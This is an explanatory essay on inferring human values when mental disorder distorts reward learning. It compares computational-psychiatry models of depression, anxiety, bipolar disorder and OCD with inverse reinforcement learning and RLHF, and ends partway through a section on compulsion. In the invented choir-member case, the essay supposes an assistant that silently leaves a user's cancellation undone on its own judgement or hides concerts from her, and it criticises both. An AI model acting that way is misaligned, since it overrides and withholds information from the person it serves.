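# What an AI that learns human values should infer when a person's reward learning is disordered

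## Learning from reward, and learning what people value

A value learner is an AI system that infers what a person values from evidence such as choices, statements or ratings, and acts on the result. Examples range from a film service that suggests titles based on a viewer's history to a personal assistant with higher stakes, which answers someone's mail and manages their subscriptions. Both rely on people's choices and statements being a fair guide to what matters to them.

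Mental disorder makes it harder to infer what people value from what they do. Depression, anxiety, mania, compulsion and addiction can alter how a person learns from good and bad experiences and how they choose afterwards, so the same act may reflect a value or a symptom. Two research fields are relevant to telling these apart. Computational psychiatry fits mathematical models of learning and choice to the behaviour of patients and healthy volunteers, and a branch of machine learning infers goals from behaviour. The fields developed separately but use nearly the same equation for choice. Much of the difficulty in separating values from symptoms comes from what researchers in each field treat as known when they use that equation.

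### How people learn from reward

Suppose that a person keeps picking an option that sometimes pays off. In the standard model they carry an expectation of what it will bring, and after each try they correct the expectation by some fraction of their error. Huys, Pizzagalli and colleagues (2013), in *Mapping anhedonia onto reinforcement learning*, a reanalysis of six experiments, write the correction in two lines:

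δ = ρr − Q

Q ← Q + εδ

Here r is the reward on this trial, 1 if it came and 0 if it did not. The person's reward sensitivity, ρ (rho), is how much a reward of fixed size is worth to them. Q is the reward they expected. The prediction error, δ (delta), is the difference between the reward received and the reward expected, and neuroscientists link it to brief bursts of activity in dopamine cells. The learning rate, ε (epsilon), lies between 0 and 1 and sets how far one prediction error moves the expectation. At ε = 1 the person expects whatever happened last time. At lower values Q is a running average in which recent outcomes count most. Some versions of the model allow separate learning rates for rewards and punishments.

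Take three people who start out expecting nothing (Q = 0) and meet the same three outcomes: a reward, another reward, then no reward.

| Person | ρ | ε | Q after trial 1 (reward) | Q after trial 2 (reward) | Q after trial 3 (none) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| Less sensitive to reward | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Slower to learn | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.288 |

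On the first trial the typical person's prediction error is 1 − 0 = 1, and their expectation rises by half of that. On the second the error is only 0.5, because they already expected 0.5. On the third it is −0.75. After one trial the less sensitive person and the slower learner have the same expectation, so nobody could tell them apart. But if the reward came on every trial, the less sensitive person's expectation would level off at 0.4, while the slower learner's would keep climbing towards 1. Reward sensitivity determines where the expectation ends up and the learning rate determines how fast it gets there, so an experimenter needs many trials to estimate both.

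A second rule turns expectations into choices. With two options, A and B, the softmax rule gives the probability of picking A as

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(Q_A − Q_B)))

where β (beta), the inverse temperature, is how consistently the person picks the option they expect to be better. At β = 0 they might as well toss a coin; at a very high β they almost never pick the worse option. Give the typical person β = 4 and an alternative worth nothing. After the third trial they pick A 82 per cent of the time. The less sensitive person, with the same β, picks it 65 per cent of the time.

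If the typical person's β drops to 1.6, they also pick A 65 per cent of the time. When expectations start at zero, every Q is proportional to ρ, so only the product of β and ρ affects the choice. Huys and colleagues point out that β can stand in exactly for ρ in their model, so someone to whom rewards mean little can look like someone who chooses erratically. They described the main result of that reanalysis as lower reward sensitivity in anhedonia (reduced pleasure or interest in things that are normally rewarding). *Learning and Choice in Mood Disorders* (Robinson and Chase, 2017) describes the same result as noisier choice, and the recorded key presses fit both descriptions.

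### Computational psychiatry, and the meaning of "disorder"

A computational psychiatrist uses these equations to learn about the person. The researcher designs the task and pays out the coins, and so knows r on every trial. The researcher looks for the values of ρ, ε and β that make the person's full sequence of choices most probable, then tests whether patients and volunteers differ in these values, or whether a rival model fits everyone's choices better. According to Robinson and Chase, one benefit is that researchers have to restate a loose phrase such as "negative bias" as a claim about a particular quantity, which they can then test against the data. Anhedonia, for instance, might come from valuing rewards less, learning more slowly or choosing more noisily, and a questionnaire will not distinguish between these.

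Noise can also hide the other influences on a person's choices. Robinson and Chase simulated 10,000 people choosing between a sure 50 cents and an even chance of a dollar. When their choices were very noisy, they gambled about half the time whatever their attitude to risk. An observer could easily have mistaken this for a preference.

The term "disorder" is less settled than any in the equations. The fifth edition of the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), psychiatry's main handbook, defines a mental disorder as a clinically significant disturbance in thinking, emotion regulation or behaviour that reflects an underlying dysfunction. It adds that disorders usually bring distress or disability, which allows for states such as mania, in which a person may feel no distress. People can report distress, and others can often observe impairment, but what makes something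 a dysfunction is disputed. Jerome Wakefield's influential 1992 account combines a value judgement, that the condition is harmful by the standards of the person's culture, with a factual claim, that some internal mechanism fails to do what it evolved to do. Critics discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Disorder (Illness)* (2019) reply that using evolutionary fitness as the standard is already a value judgement. Christopher Boorse's statistical alternative defines dysfunction as functioning below the level typical of the species for one's age and sex, but someone must still choose the comparison group and the cut-off. *What is in a name?* (Petretto, Mura and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 64 papers from fifty years of this argument and found no agreed definition. Biology cannot yet settle the question either, because Alzheimer's disease is the only diagnosis in the manual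 with an established biological marker, according to Scientific American's *Psychiatrists plan to overhaul the mental health bible*. An AI therefore should not treat a low estimate of ρ as a diagnosis, or a diagnosis as proof that any particular wish is a symptom.

### How a machine infers values

A reward function gives each outcome a number for how good it is to the person. Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that scores well on a given reward function. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, infers the reward function from observed behaviour. In outline, the system proposes a reward function, works out how someone with that reward function would act, compares this with what the person did, and adjusts the proposal. Bayesian versions assign probabilities to a range of candidate reward functions. Economists independently developed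 much the same mathematics, as Rawat and Rust (2026) show in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of both traditions. The largest published application they know of is Google Maps, whose engineers inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

The choice step is the softmax rule run in reverse. If a commuter takes the river path instead of the road on eight mornings out of ten, then β times the difference in reward between the two routes equals ln(0.8/0.2), about 1.39. An analyst who assumes β = 1 will conclude that the path is better by 1.39, while one who assumes β = 4 will conclude that it is better by only 0.35. The analyst can infer only the difference in reward, not its absolute level, and needs a value for β to do even that. Choices that unfold over time add a further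 problem. Rawat and Rust explain that whole families of reward functions imply identical behaviour in one environment but different behaviour once the environment changes. Without extra assumptions, the reward function is not identifiable, meaning that the available data could not determine it even in principle.

The usual extra assumption is about the planner, which is whatever turns a person's reward function into behaviour, including biases and errors. Most methods assume that people choose well apart from random noise. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, object that people deviate from good choices systematically, giving the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict this person's next cigarette very well and still be wrong about what they value. Collecting more data does not help,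 because it averages out random errors but not a steady bias, so the system becomes more confident in the wrong answer.

People are also often still finding out what they like. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, consider a viewer who samples several genres before discovering a taste for thrillers. In one of their models, the viewer applies the softmax rule to a current estimate of each option's reward, which may be wrong. They prove that an observer who sees only the choices can recover the true rewards up to a constant that has to be fixed in advance. Their proof requires the average error in the viewer's estimates to shrink towards zero. This is reasonable to assume of a curious viewer, but it is a much stronger assumption about someone who has stopped trying the things they used to enjoy.

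Developers can also ask people directly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots, annotators compare two answers and pick the better one, and developers fit a model that scores answers to match these choices. The probability that an annotator prefers the first answer is again the softmax rule, with the two scores in place of Q_A and Q_B. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, note that developers typically fix one β for all annotators and all comparisons, which treats every mistake as the same kind of random slip. But cognitive biases lead many people to make the same mistake. For example, when told about a politically active philosophy graduate named Linda, most people judge it more probable that she is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller, even though every feminist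 bank teller is a bank teller.

Horter and colleagues therefore separate the preferences people express from the ones they hold underneath. Where a language model flags a verdict as probably shaped by bias, they lower β so that the verdict counts for less. This does not reveal what the annotator would otherwise have preferred. The study's test questions also had a correct or least biased answer to check against, but no such answer is available when the question is whether a person still cares about something they have given up.

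Psychiatrists and value learners thus solve the same equation for different unknowns. The psychiatrist knows the rewards because they paid them out, and estimates the person's ρ, ε and β. The value learner assumes that the person chooses in a standard way and estimates the rewards. When a depressed person uses an AI assistant at home, nobody has measured the rewards or the person's ρ, ε and β.

### The choir member

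Consider an invented case. A woman has sung alto in an amateur choir for nine years. In the autumn she becomes depressed. Three rehearsals in a row go badly, she misses the next six, and then she asks the AI assistant that handles her correspondence to cancel her membership. The assistant has her calendar, her old messages about the choir, the absences and the request. At least four readings fit:

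- She no longer values singing. Her reward function has changed, as people's do, and the depression may have little to do with it.
- She values singing as she always did but expects no pleasure from it.
- She has over-learned from a few bad evenings.
- She is choosing almost at random, and the request reflects very little.

A value learner built on the usual assumption, that people pick the better option apart from some noise, will favour the first reading. The six absences and the request all support that reading, so the learner will lower its estimate of how much she values singing.

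The second reading covers several possibilities. Robinson and Chase mention a proposal to divide anhedonia into anticipatory, decisional and consummatory parts. The singer may foresee no pleasure in an evening that she would in fact enjoy. She may foresee pleasure but be unable to take it into account when she decides. Or she may be right that the evening would feel flat, and still care about the choir. The learning equations cannot represent this last possibility, because they have a single term, ρr, for what an evening is worth to her, and no separate term for how much it matters to her when it gives no pleasure. A low estimate of ρ is therefore consistent with both of the first two readings.

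A numerical example shows how over-learning could work. Suppose she expected 0.8 from a rehearsal and an evening at home is worth 0.3. With a learning rate of 0.1, three rehearsals with no reward would lower her expectation to 0.58, and she would probably keep going. With a learning rate of 0.5, it would fall to 0.1, and she would probably stay at home. Her expectation would then stay at 0.1, because in this model Q changes only when she attends, and she would miss any good rehearsal that would correct it.

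Random choice is a poor explanation of the absences, since a fair coin lands on a side named in advance six times in a row only once in 64 attempts. It explains the single request better. She could also have both over-learned from the bad evenings and chosen erratically.

### What to believe and what to do

The assistant should separate what it believes about her values from what it does about her request. Its beliefs should be probabilities over the readings, based only on evidence about her, such as how she talked about the choir in good years, how she has reacted to low spells before, and what she says if someone asks. What it does should also depend on who is entitled to decide, how bad each mistake would be, and how easily anyone could undo it. The choir's rules for taking members back, for example, matter to this decision but are not evidence about whether she still values singing.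 If the choir takes lapsed members back at any time, she can reverse a mistaken cancellation with an email. If there is a waiting list for altos, she may lose her place.

What the assistant believes about her values doesn't settle what it should do. It might be 90 per cent sure that she still values singing and still have to cancel her choir membership, because the membership is hers and she has asked. It might also have no idea which reading is right and still do well to ask whether she would rather pause the membership than end it. Confusing the two questions leads to two kinds of mistake. The assistant might conclude that she still loves singing and quietly leave the request undone for that reason, without considering whether the decision was its to make. Or it might carry out the request but also record it as proof that she dislikes singing, in which case it may go on hiding the choir's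 concerts from her long after she has recovered.

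## Depression, anxiety and bipolar disorder: what the experiments show about learning and valuation

Two of the explanations for the choir singer's request are that rewards count for less with her and that she has over-learned from a few bad evenings. Psychiatrists measure the first in the laboratory as reward sensitivity and the second as the learning rate for bad outcomes. Studies have estimated both in people with depression, anxiety and bipolar disorder. On average, patients differ from healthy volunteers, but most of the differences are small, and two large pooled analyses disagree about which quantity has changed.

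### Do rewards count for less in depression?

The reanalysis by Huys and colleagues uses data from a simple perceptual task. A face without a mouth appears on a screen. Then a mouth either 13 or 11.5 millimetres long flashes up for a tenth of a second, and the participant presses one key for long and another for short. Correct answers earn money 75 per cent of the time for one mouth, called "rich", and 30 per cent of the time for the other, called "lean". Nobody tells the participants about this difference, and wrong answers cost them nothing.

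The mouths are hard to tell apart, so participants often have to guess, and they earn more by guessing the rich key. Over three blocks of 100 trials, healthy volunteers typically develop a bias towards that key. A weak bias could come from low reward sensitivity or slow learning. To separate the two, Huys and colleagues fitted the learning equations to individual key presses in 392 sessions from 313 people. The participants included 23 people in an episode of major depression, 19 outpatients with bipolar disorder, people who had recovered from depression, and volunteers who believed they might receive an electric shock. Another 24 volunteers took either a placebo or a small dose of pramipexole, a drug that acts on dopamine receptors.

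People with more anhedonia were less sensitive to reward, but their learning rates were not clearly different. Lower reward sensitivity also explained the depressed patients' choices much better than a lower learning rate did. A low dose of pramipexole, in contrast, reduced the learning rate more than reward sensitivity. This fits the link between dopamine bursts and the prediction error, because the drug probably weakens those bursts at that dose.

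The evidence for this result is limited. The comparison assumed that the groups differed and tested only whether reward sensitivity or learning rate better explained the difference. When Huys and colleagues compared each version with a model in which the groups did not differ, neither had strong support. Estimates of reward sensitivity and learning rate also correlated at −0.41 across participants, partly because raising one can compensate for lowering the other. In this model, lower reward sensitivity is also indistinguishable from noisier choice. The dopamine finding comes from a single experiment.

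The task measures how strongly past rewards affect later choices, so low reward sensitivity does not mean that a person enjoys things less at the time. Huys and colleagues point out that several studies found no link between people's anhedonia scores and how pleasant they found a sugar solution, and that in one study of daily life depressed people reacted more strongly than others to good events. A depressed singer might therefore enjoy a rehearsal as much as the other singers do, but that enjoyment might have less effect on whether they come back.

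Brown, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Disruptions in Individuals With Depression and Sensitivity to Symptom Change*, found almost the reverse. They asked 101 people, 69 of them with depression, to choose repeatedly between two abstract symbols. Participants tried to win more money in some blocks and to lose less in others, and the better symbol gave the better outcome 75 per cent of the time. Among the depressed participants, those with more anhedonia had a lower learning rate for rewards and a higher sensitivity to them. Both links disappeared when the analysis included the healthy participants.

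Part of this conflict arises because "sensitivity" has a different meaning in each model. In the model that Brown and colleagues used, sensitivity widens the gap between large and small rewards, whereas in the 2013 model it sets the value of a single fixed reward. A person could therefore score low on one and high on the other. But the difference in meaning does not explain why learning rates were associated with anhedonia in one analysis and not in the other.

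Brown and colleagues also asked whether learning changes as people get better. Twenty-eight of the depressed participants chose to take a 12-week course of cognitive behavioural therapy and then repeated the task. The more their symptoms improved, the more their learning rate for rewards rose. The model also includes a constant that raises or lowers the value of every outcome by the same amount. Before treatment, this constant tended to be more negative in people with more distress, as if each loss were slightly bigger than it was. It rose as symptoms improved.

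This is weak evidence that the parameters change with the illness. The 90 per cent interval for the learning-rate result ran from 0.001 to 0.41, so it only just excluded zero, or no relation. Healthy participants who repeated the task had stable estimates, so practice is unlikely to explain the change. But the study did not retest untreated depressed participants, so the improvement could have come from the therapy or from the passage of time.

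### Effort, and what people say they want

The singer has to leave the house to get to a rehearsal. Most everyday rewards take some effort, but the mouth task leaves effort out.

Valton, Mkrtchian and colleagues (2025), in *A computational approach to understanding effort-based decision-making in depression*, offered people virtual apples for squeezing a handgrip. Each of the 80 offers combined a reward of 3 to 12 apples with a required force of 20 to 80 per cent of the person's maximum grip, held for three seconds. The participants were 41 people with current depression, 46 who had recovered from it, 36 healthy people with a depressed close relative, and 57 with no family history. None took psychiatric medication.

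People with current or past depression were less willing to accept offers in general, however many apples were at stake and however hard they had to squeeze. The gap was about 0.39 standard deviations. Valton and colleagues had predicted that depressed people would care less about the apples and mind the effort more, but they found neither effect. They suggest that the reluctance might reflect low confidence in succeeding, although everyone succeeded at similar rates. Since people who had recovered showed the same reluctance, it might be a lasting trait or a mark left by the illness. The evidence is weakened by the fact that the currently depressed group differed clearly from the healthy relatives but not from the participants with no family history.

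If this kind of general reluctance keeps the singer at home, she will turn down most outings, and her absences will be poor evidence of how she feels about choirs. An assistant that could see only her choir calendar couldn't tell that she was turning down other outings too.

The same study shows that findings on reward sensitivity are unstable. In a first sample of 67 healthy volunteers, people with lower mood were less sensitive to reward, with a correlation of −0.34. Among participants in the main study who had never been depressed, the correlation reversed to +0.25.

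People's own reports may be more consistent. Sahni, Frey and McCabe (2025), in *Anhedonia is associated with computational impairments in reward and effort learning*, asked 155 people aged 16 to 25 to learn which of two shapes more often led to a photograph of a puppy instead of an adult dog. Earlier work had shown that young people find puppies more rewarding. Participants who reported less ability to look forward to pleasure also said they liked and wanted the puppy pictures less, with correlations of about 0.31 for each. In their choices, by contrast, anhedonia was linked only to slightly more noise, which was not significant after correction for the number of tests, and learning rates were unrelated to symptoms.

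These results give only limited support to the idea that asking people what they want is a better guide than watching them choose. The anhedonia score and the ratings were both self-reports, so some agreement between them is to be expected, and 25 trials per block give only a rough estimate of how anyone learns. Most of the participants also had no diagnosis of depression.

### Learning more from bad outcomes

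A person could value good outcomes as much as anyone and still become pessimistic by learning more from bad ones. The mouth task could not have detected this because it had no punishments. Pike and Robinson (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in Patients With Mood and Anxiety Disorders vs Control Individuals*, looked for this pattern in 27 studies with 3,085 participants, including 1,242 patients. Their two analyses gave different results. The table gives the difference between patients and controls in standard deviations, with positive numbers where patients had the higher value.

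| Quantity | Studies that estimated it | Conventional analysis (95% interval) | Simulation analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse temperature | 19 of 27 | −0.215 (−0.354 to −0.077) | 0.003 |
| Learning rate for punishments | 14 of 27 | −0.037 (−0.306 to 0.232) | 0.107 |
| Learning rate for rewards | 14 of 27 | −0.152 (−0.310 to 0.006) | −0.021 |
| Single learning rate for both | 9 of 27 | 0.196 (−0.044 to 0.437) | 0.041 |

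The conventional analysis pools the original researchers' parameter estimates, and it found a reliable difference only in the inverse temperature, meaning that patients chose less consistently. But no parameter appeared in all 27 studies, and only about half of them had separate learning rates for rewards and punishments. The studies also used different tasks and models, so their learning rates were not necessarily comparable.

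For the simulation analysis, Pike and Robinson used each participant's estimated parameters and the original researchers' preferred model to simulate how that participant would have chosen in five new tasks. They then fitted one common set of models to all the simulated choices. Patients now had higher learning rates for punishments and slightly lower ones for rewards, and the difference in inverse temperature almost vanished.

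One reason for the disagreement is that the conventional figure for punishment learning draws on 14 studies and the simulated figure on all 27. Another is that a model can only represent a difference between people through the parameters it has. Suppose a patient over-learns from bad outcomes, but the researcher's model has a single learning rate for good and bad outcomes. The model will fit the patient's choices poorly, and the fitting procedure may treat the misfit as noise, which lowers the inverse temperature. The simulation cannot fully correct this, because choices simulated from a model with no separate rate for punishments won't reflect one.

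The simulation was also worse at recovering differences in sensitivity than differences in learning rates, so its near-zero figure for inverse temperature is weak evidence that patients and controls choose equally consistently. The difference in inverse temperature grew in a further analysis that took account of study quality. The printed interval for the punishment result, 0.107 to 0.108, is so narrow because the method generated millions of simulated estimates, and a new sample of patients could produce a number outside it. The effect is also small. A randomly chosen patient would have a higher punishment learning rate than a randomly chosen control about 53 times in 100.

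Even so, the result supports a different explanation from the one proposed in 2013. If Huys and colleagues are right, depressed people get less from rewards, and treatment should aim to help them enjoy good events more. Pike and Robinson tentatively conclude that how people learn from outcomes matters more than how much they like or dislike them. On their account, a therapist might encourage someone to pause after a setback before changing what they do.

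Over-learning from bad outcomes and low reward sensitivity can lead to similar behavior. Suppose an activity goes well half the time, which is worth +1, and badly half the time, which is worth −1. Someone who learns equally from both outcomes will come to expect about 0. Someone with a learning rate of 0.4 for bad outcomes and 0.3 for good ones will come to expect about −0.14. Someone who learns equally from both, but for whom a good outcome is worth only 0.7, will come to expect about −0.15. The over-learner and the person with low reward sensitivity will therefore avoid the activity to much the same degree. But the over-learner still values a good outcome at 1 and expects too little from the activity. The person with low reward sensitivity has an accurate expectation, because a good outcome is now worth less to them.

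The 2013 and 2022 analyses could both be right about different people. Neville, Mendl and colleagues (2023) note in *A primer on the use of computational modelling to investigate affective states* that the 2013 analysis linked low reward sensitivity to depression with anhedonia, whereas the 2022 analysis covered a broader range of mood and anxiety disorders. Each analysis was also better able to detect the effect it reported, because the 2013 task had no punishments to learn from and the 2022 simulation was poor at detecting differences in sensitivity.

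### Anxiety and a changing world

The right learning rate depends on how likely it is that the world has changed, so a high learning rate is not always a mistake. *Understanding learning through uncertainty and bias* (Bruckner, Heekeren and Nassar, 2025) uses the example of a bakery. The same pastry varies a little from day to day, so one disappointing croissant should hardly change a regular customer's opinion. It should change that opinion a good deal if the bakery has just hired a new pastry chef.

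Browning, Behrens and colleagues (2015), in *Anxious individuals have difficulty learning the causal statistics of aversive environments*, tested whether anxious people make this adjustment. Participants chose between two actions to avoid something unpleasant. According to *Modeling Trait Anxiety*, the odds attached to each action stayed the same in one condition and reversed at regular intervals in the other, where an ideal learner would use a higher learning rate. People with low trait anxiety (a general proneness to worry) adjusted their learning rate roughly as an ideal learner would, while people with high trait anxiety adjusted theirs less.

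On this view there is no typical anxious learning rate. An anxious person might learn too fast when their circumstances are stable or too slowly when they are changing. Bruckner and colleagues suggest more generally that many apparent learning impairments in psychiatric disorders come from misjudging how much to learn, not from an inability to learn. If the singer's choir has just appointed a new conductor, three bad rehearsals in a row are good evidence about the next one, so a system that treated every sharp change of mind as a symptom would misjudge her.

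*Expecting the unexpected*, a review of learning under uncertainty, says later researchers reported the same lack of adjustment in people with a mixture of anxious and depressive symptoms. It also describes a different explanation, from Piray and Daw, that anxious people mistake randomness for change, so they would take an ordinary run of bad luck as a sign that conditions had shifted for good.

Other experiments suggest that the difficulty lies in learning about safety. In *Computational Modelling Reveals Slower Safety Learning and Threat Extinction*, Kerr, Purves and colleagues (2026) used a smartphone app to show 145 young adults two coloured circles. A loud, unpleasant noise followed one circle on nine of its twelve appearances and never followed the other. After a break, the noise no longer followed either circle. Each time a circle appeared, participants rated how strongly they expected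 the noise.

More anxious participants learned which circle was dangerous no faster than others, but they were slower to learn that the other circle was safe (a correlation of −0.21) and that the dangerous one had become safe (−0.22). This is hard to reconcile with a simple reading of the 2022 result that patients learn more from punishment. But these volunteers were not patients, and they rated what would happen instead of choosing what to do. The evidence on safety is also mixed. In *Associations between aversive learning processes and transdiagnostic psychiatric symptoms*, a study of the general population, people with more physical symptoms of anxiety tended to overestimate how safe they were.

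### Mood that colours reward

In bipolar disorder, periods of depression alternate with periods of mania or a milder form of it, in which people may feel elated, sleep little and take on far more than usual. A single fixed reward sensitivity cannot easily describe someone whose outlook changes this much. Eldar and Niv proposed that mood alters how large a reward seems. *Parameters as Trait Indicators* describes this as a loop in which repeatedly getting more than expected improves mood, and a good mood makes the next reward seem bigger. Losses worsen mood in the same way, and a bad mood makes the next outcome seem worse. One parameter, *f*, sets how strongly mood affects the perceived value of outcomes, and a high value of *f* can make mood unstable.

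Suppose a good mood makes a reward of 1 feel like 1.2, and the person learns to expect 1.2. When their mood returns to normal, the same reward feels like 1 and disappoints them. Enough disappointments lower their mood, and the reward then feels like 0.8. A value learner would see enthusiasm followed by disenchantment and might infer that the person's values had changed twice, although the reward had stayed the same.

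*Mood as Representation of Momentum* summarises the main experiment, which used a wheel of fortune. Participants learned about one set of slot machines, won or lost $7 on a single spin of the wheel, learned about a second set with similar odds, and then chose between machines from the two sets. Among people who described themselves as emotionally unstable, the spin affected both their mood and their later choices. Winners preferred the second set, which they had played in a better mood, and losers preferred the first, which they had played before the spin. So a brief mood created a preference that outlasted it, even though the two sets paid out about equally.

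Medication can affect this process. *A mechanistic account of serotonin's impact on mood* describes a similar experiment with SSRIs, a common class of antidepressant. Each participant won £7 to £9 on one wheel draw and lost a similar amount on another. The drug caused good moods to influence what people learned. A system that compares a person's choices before and after treatment should not assume that the treatment simply restored their old way of learning.

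Evidence from bipolar disorder itself gives the theory less support. In *Neural signatures of risk-taking adaptions across health, bipolar disorder, and lithium treatment*, researchers collected daily mood ratings and choices from people at home. Mood varied most in the patients with bipolar disorder. Winning made people happier and losing made them less happy, but this reaction was not clearly stronger in patients. People with more unstable moods chose more randomly, but they were not clearly more sensitive to losses. These results are consistent with unstable mood disturbing choice, but they don't clearly show that it does so by making rewards and losses seem larger or smaller.

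Mania is harder still to study. The bipolar patients whom Huys and colleagues included were all between episodes, and the wheel experiment sorted people by how they described themselves. *Linking reinforcement learning, working memory, and choice dynamics to age and symptoms* (Frogner, Dahl and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier study of adolescents, 28 of whom had a history of bipolar disorder. Participants with more severe manic symptoms at the time relied less on working memory as they learned, and what they held in it was less stable. Someone in that state might repeat a bad choice because they forgot how it went last time, not because they valued the outcome differently.

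### How well the measurements hold up

All of these studies assume that a fitted number such as a learning rate describes the person, and would be much the same in another week or another task. Pike, Board and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *The recoverability, reliability, and generalizability of reward processing parameters*. In their study, 548 adults in the UK completed five tasks and mental health questionnaires online, and 115 of them repeated the tasks two weeks later.

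The estimates passed the more basic tests. When Pike and colleagues simulated choices from known parameter values, their fitting procedure mostly recovered those values. Most estimates were also fairly stable over the two weeks. Average agreement between the two sessions was 0.43, where 1 is perfect, and 0.64 when they analysed both sessions in a single model that allowed for uncertainty in the estimates.

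The exception was a modified version of the mouth task that used moving dots instead of faces. Its estimates of reward sensitivity were the hardest to recover of any in the study, and three of its four parameters had a retest reliability of zero. This suggests that the kind of task behind the 2013 result can measure individuals poorly, though the modifications were too substantial for this to refute that result.

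Agreement between tasks was much worse. Only two tasks produced learning rates, and a person's rate in one did not predict their rate in the other. The strongest correlation was between inverse temperatures in two of the tasks, at about 0.23, or 0.35 after allowing for uncertainty. This weak agreement is also a problem for the simulation analysis by Pike and Robinson, which assumed that people would have the same parameters in five new tasks.

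Links to symptoms were even weaker, at around r = 0.1, so symptoms account for about 1 per cent of the variation in a parameter. Before collecting the data, Pike and colleagues had predicted that people with more depressive symptoms would have higher punishment learning rates, as the 2022 result implied. The correlation was 0.07 and not statistically significant. Lower reward sensitivity was associated with low mood in a task about mental effort, but only on one of the two measures of depression.

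Pike and colleagues give several reasons not to abandon the approach. Their volunteers were an unselected online sample and most had few symptoms, which limits how large any correlation could be. If learning changes only once an illness passes some threshold, a survey of the general population could miss a difference that a comparison of patients with controls would find. Measurement noise also weakens correlations, although these stayed small after the researchers allowed for it. The questionnaires cover weeks or longer, while a task samples at most half an hour of choices.

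The argument that only illness beyond some threshold changes learning is plausible but hard to confirm. Frogner and colleagues tested 193 people aged 12 to 24 from the general population and found weak to moderate evidence that learning parameters had no relation to symptoms of anxiety or depression. That result fits the threshold argument, but it would also be expected if the earlier findings in patients were unreliable, and some of them may be. Pike and colleagues list several failed replications, including a 2024 study by Satti and colleagues that found no systematic effect of trait anxiety on learning under uncertainty. Another, by Suddell and colleagues, looked at anxious depression before and after treatment and found little sign of the poor adjustment that Browning and colleagues had reported. A shortage of people with serious symptoms is unlikely to explain that result.

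Some instability may be real change in the person, since a parameter that depends on mood should change when mood does. In *Test–retest reliability of reinforcement learning parameters*, people seemed to learn more from losses when they were stressed and less when they were happy. But this appeared in only one of the two tasks, so the effect of mood may also depend on the task.

Evidence like this justifies at most a small change in a value learner's probability estimates. On average, people with depression seem less willing to take on effort, and there is some evidence that rewards influence their choices less or that bad outcomes influence them more. A developer who built in a correction, for instance by assuming that depressed users' choices understate what they value by some fixed proportion, would have to guess that proportion because none of these studies supplies it. The findings also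 conflict on which quantity to correct.

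## Compulsion and addiction: when action and valuation come apart

The choir singer may be giving up something she still values, whereas people with compulsions or addictions often keep doing things they value little, or far less than their behaviour suggests. Someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) may wash their hands dozens of times a day and wish they could stop. OCD involves obsessions, which are intrusive, unwanted thoughts, and compulsions, which are acts the person feels driven to repeat. According to *Mapping Compulsivity in the DSM-5 Obsessive Compulsive and Related Disorders*, many patients know that their compulsions do little to bring about anything they want, and describe them as unwanted habits. Psychiatrists call such symptoms ego-dystonic, meaning that the person experiences them as alien.

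### Habits and goals

An action is goal-directed if the person does it because they expect it to bring something they currently want, and habitual if a familiar cue triggers it regardless of what it now brings. Psychologists distinguish the two with a test called outcome devaluation. They train someone to act for an outcome, make the outcome worthless, and see whether the person keeps acting.

*Enhanced Avoidance Habits in Relation to History of Early-Life Stress* describes a version with electric shocks. Participants learned to prevent a shock to the left or right wrist by responding to a warning with the left or right foot. The experimenter then disconnected one of the two electrodes, which made responding to its warning unnecessary. After three training trials per warning, people with OCD did as well as healthy volunteers. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports that after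 another 30, they made more unnecessary responses than the volunteers. In a similar test with points instead of shocks, patients kept responding for outcomes that no longer earned points.

These results do not prove that the patients were acting from habit. *Goal-directed learning and obsessive–compulsive disorder* reports that in the points test, patients had also learned less about which response produced which outcome, so some may not have known which response to stop making. Repetition alone is also a poor explanation, because *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five failed attempts to create habits by overtraining people. *Action sequence learning, habits, and automaticity in obsessive-compulsive disorder* adds that people usually have several goals at once, some of them unstated, and an experimenter may devalue only one. For example, a participant might press the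 pedal for the dead electrode as a precaution.

### The two-step task

A second method measures how much people plan ahead. Model-based control uses a mental map of where each action leads. Model-free control repeats actions that were rewarded before, and researchers often treat it as a stand-in for habit. *Characterizing a psychiatric symptom dimension related to deficits in goal-directed control* (Gillan, Kosinski and colleagues, 2016) separated the two with a game of 200 trials. On each trial the player chooses between two pictures. The left one leads to a blue screen 70 per cent of the time and an orange screen otherwise, and the right one has the opposite odds. On the second screen the player chooses another picture, which may pay 25 cents. The chances of payment drift slowly, so the player has to keep learning.

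Suppose a player picks the left picture, happens to land on the orange screen, and wins. A purely model-free player credits the left picture for the win. If they expected 0.5 from each first picture and have a learning rate of 0.5, their expectation for left rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.75 while right stays at 0.5, so they pick left again.

A purely model-based player gives the credit to the orange screen. Suppose they now put their chance of winning at 0.7 on orange and 0.4 on blue. Their two options are worth:

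Left: 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.49

Right: 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.61

The second player switches to the right picture because it is the better route to orange. The two players make opposite choices after the same win, although both want only the money. A value learner that ignored how people plan might conclude that the first player liked the left picture.

Most people mix the two strategies. Gillan and colleagues measured the model-based share by how much the route to a reward, not just the reward itself, affected whether players repeated their first choice. They recruited adults in the United States online, without screening for diagnoses. In a first sample of 548, model-based learning was 14 per cent lower for each standard deviation increase in OCD symptoms. In a second sample, 1,413 people also answered questionnaires on depression, anxiety, alcohol, eating and other problems. Their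 answers to 209 questions formed three clusters, which the researchers named anxious-depression, social withdrawal, and compulsive behaviour and intrusive thought. Each standard deviation increase on the compulsive dimension was associated with 17 per cent less model-based learning. Neither of the other two dimensions was clearly related to model-based learning when tested alone.

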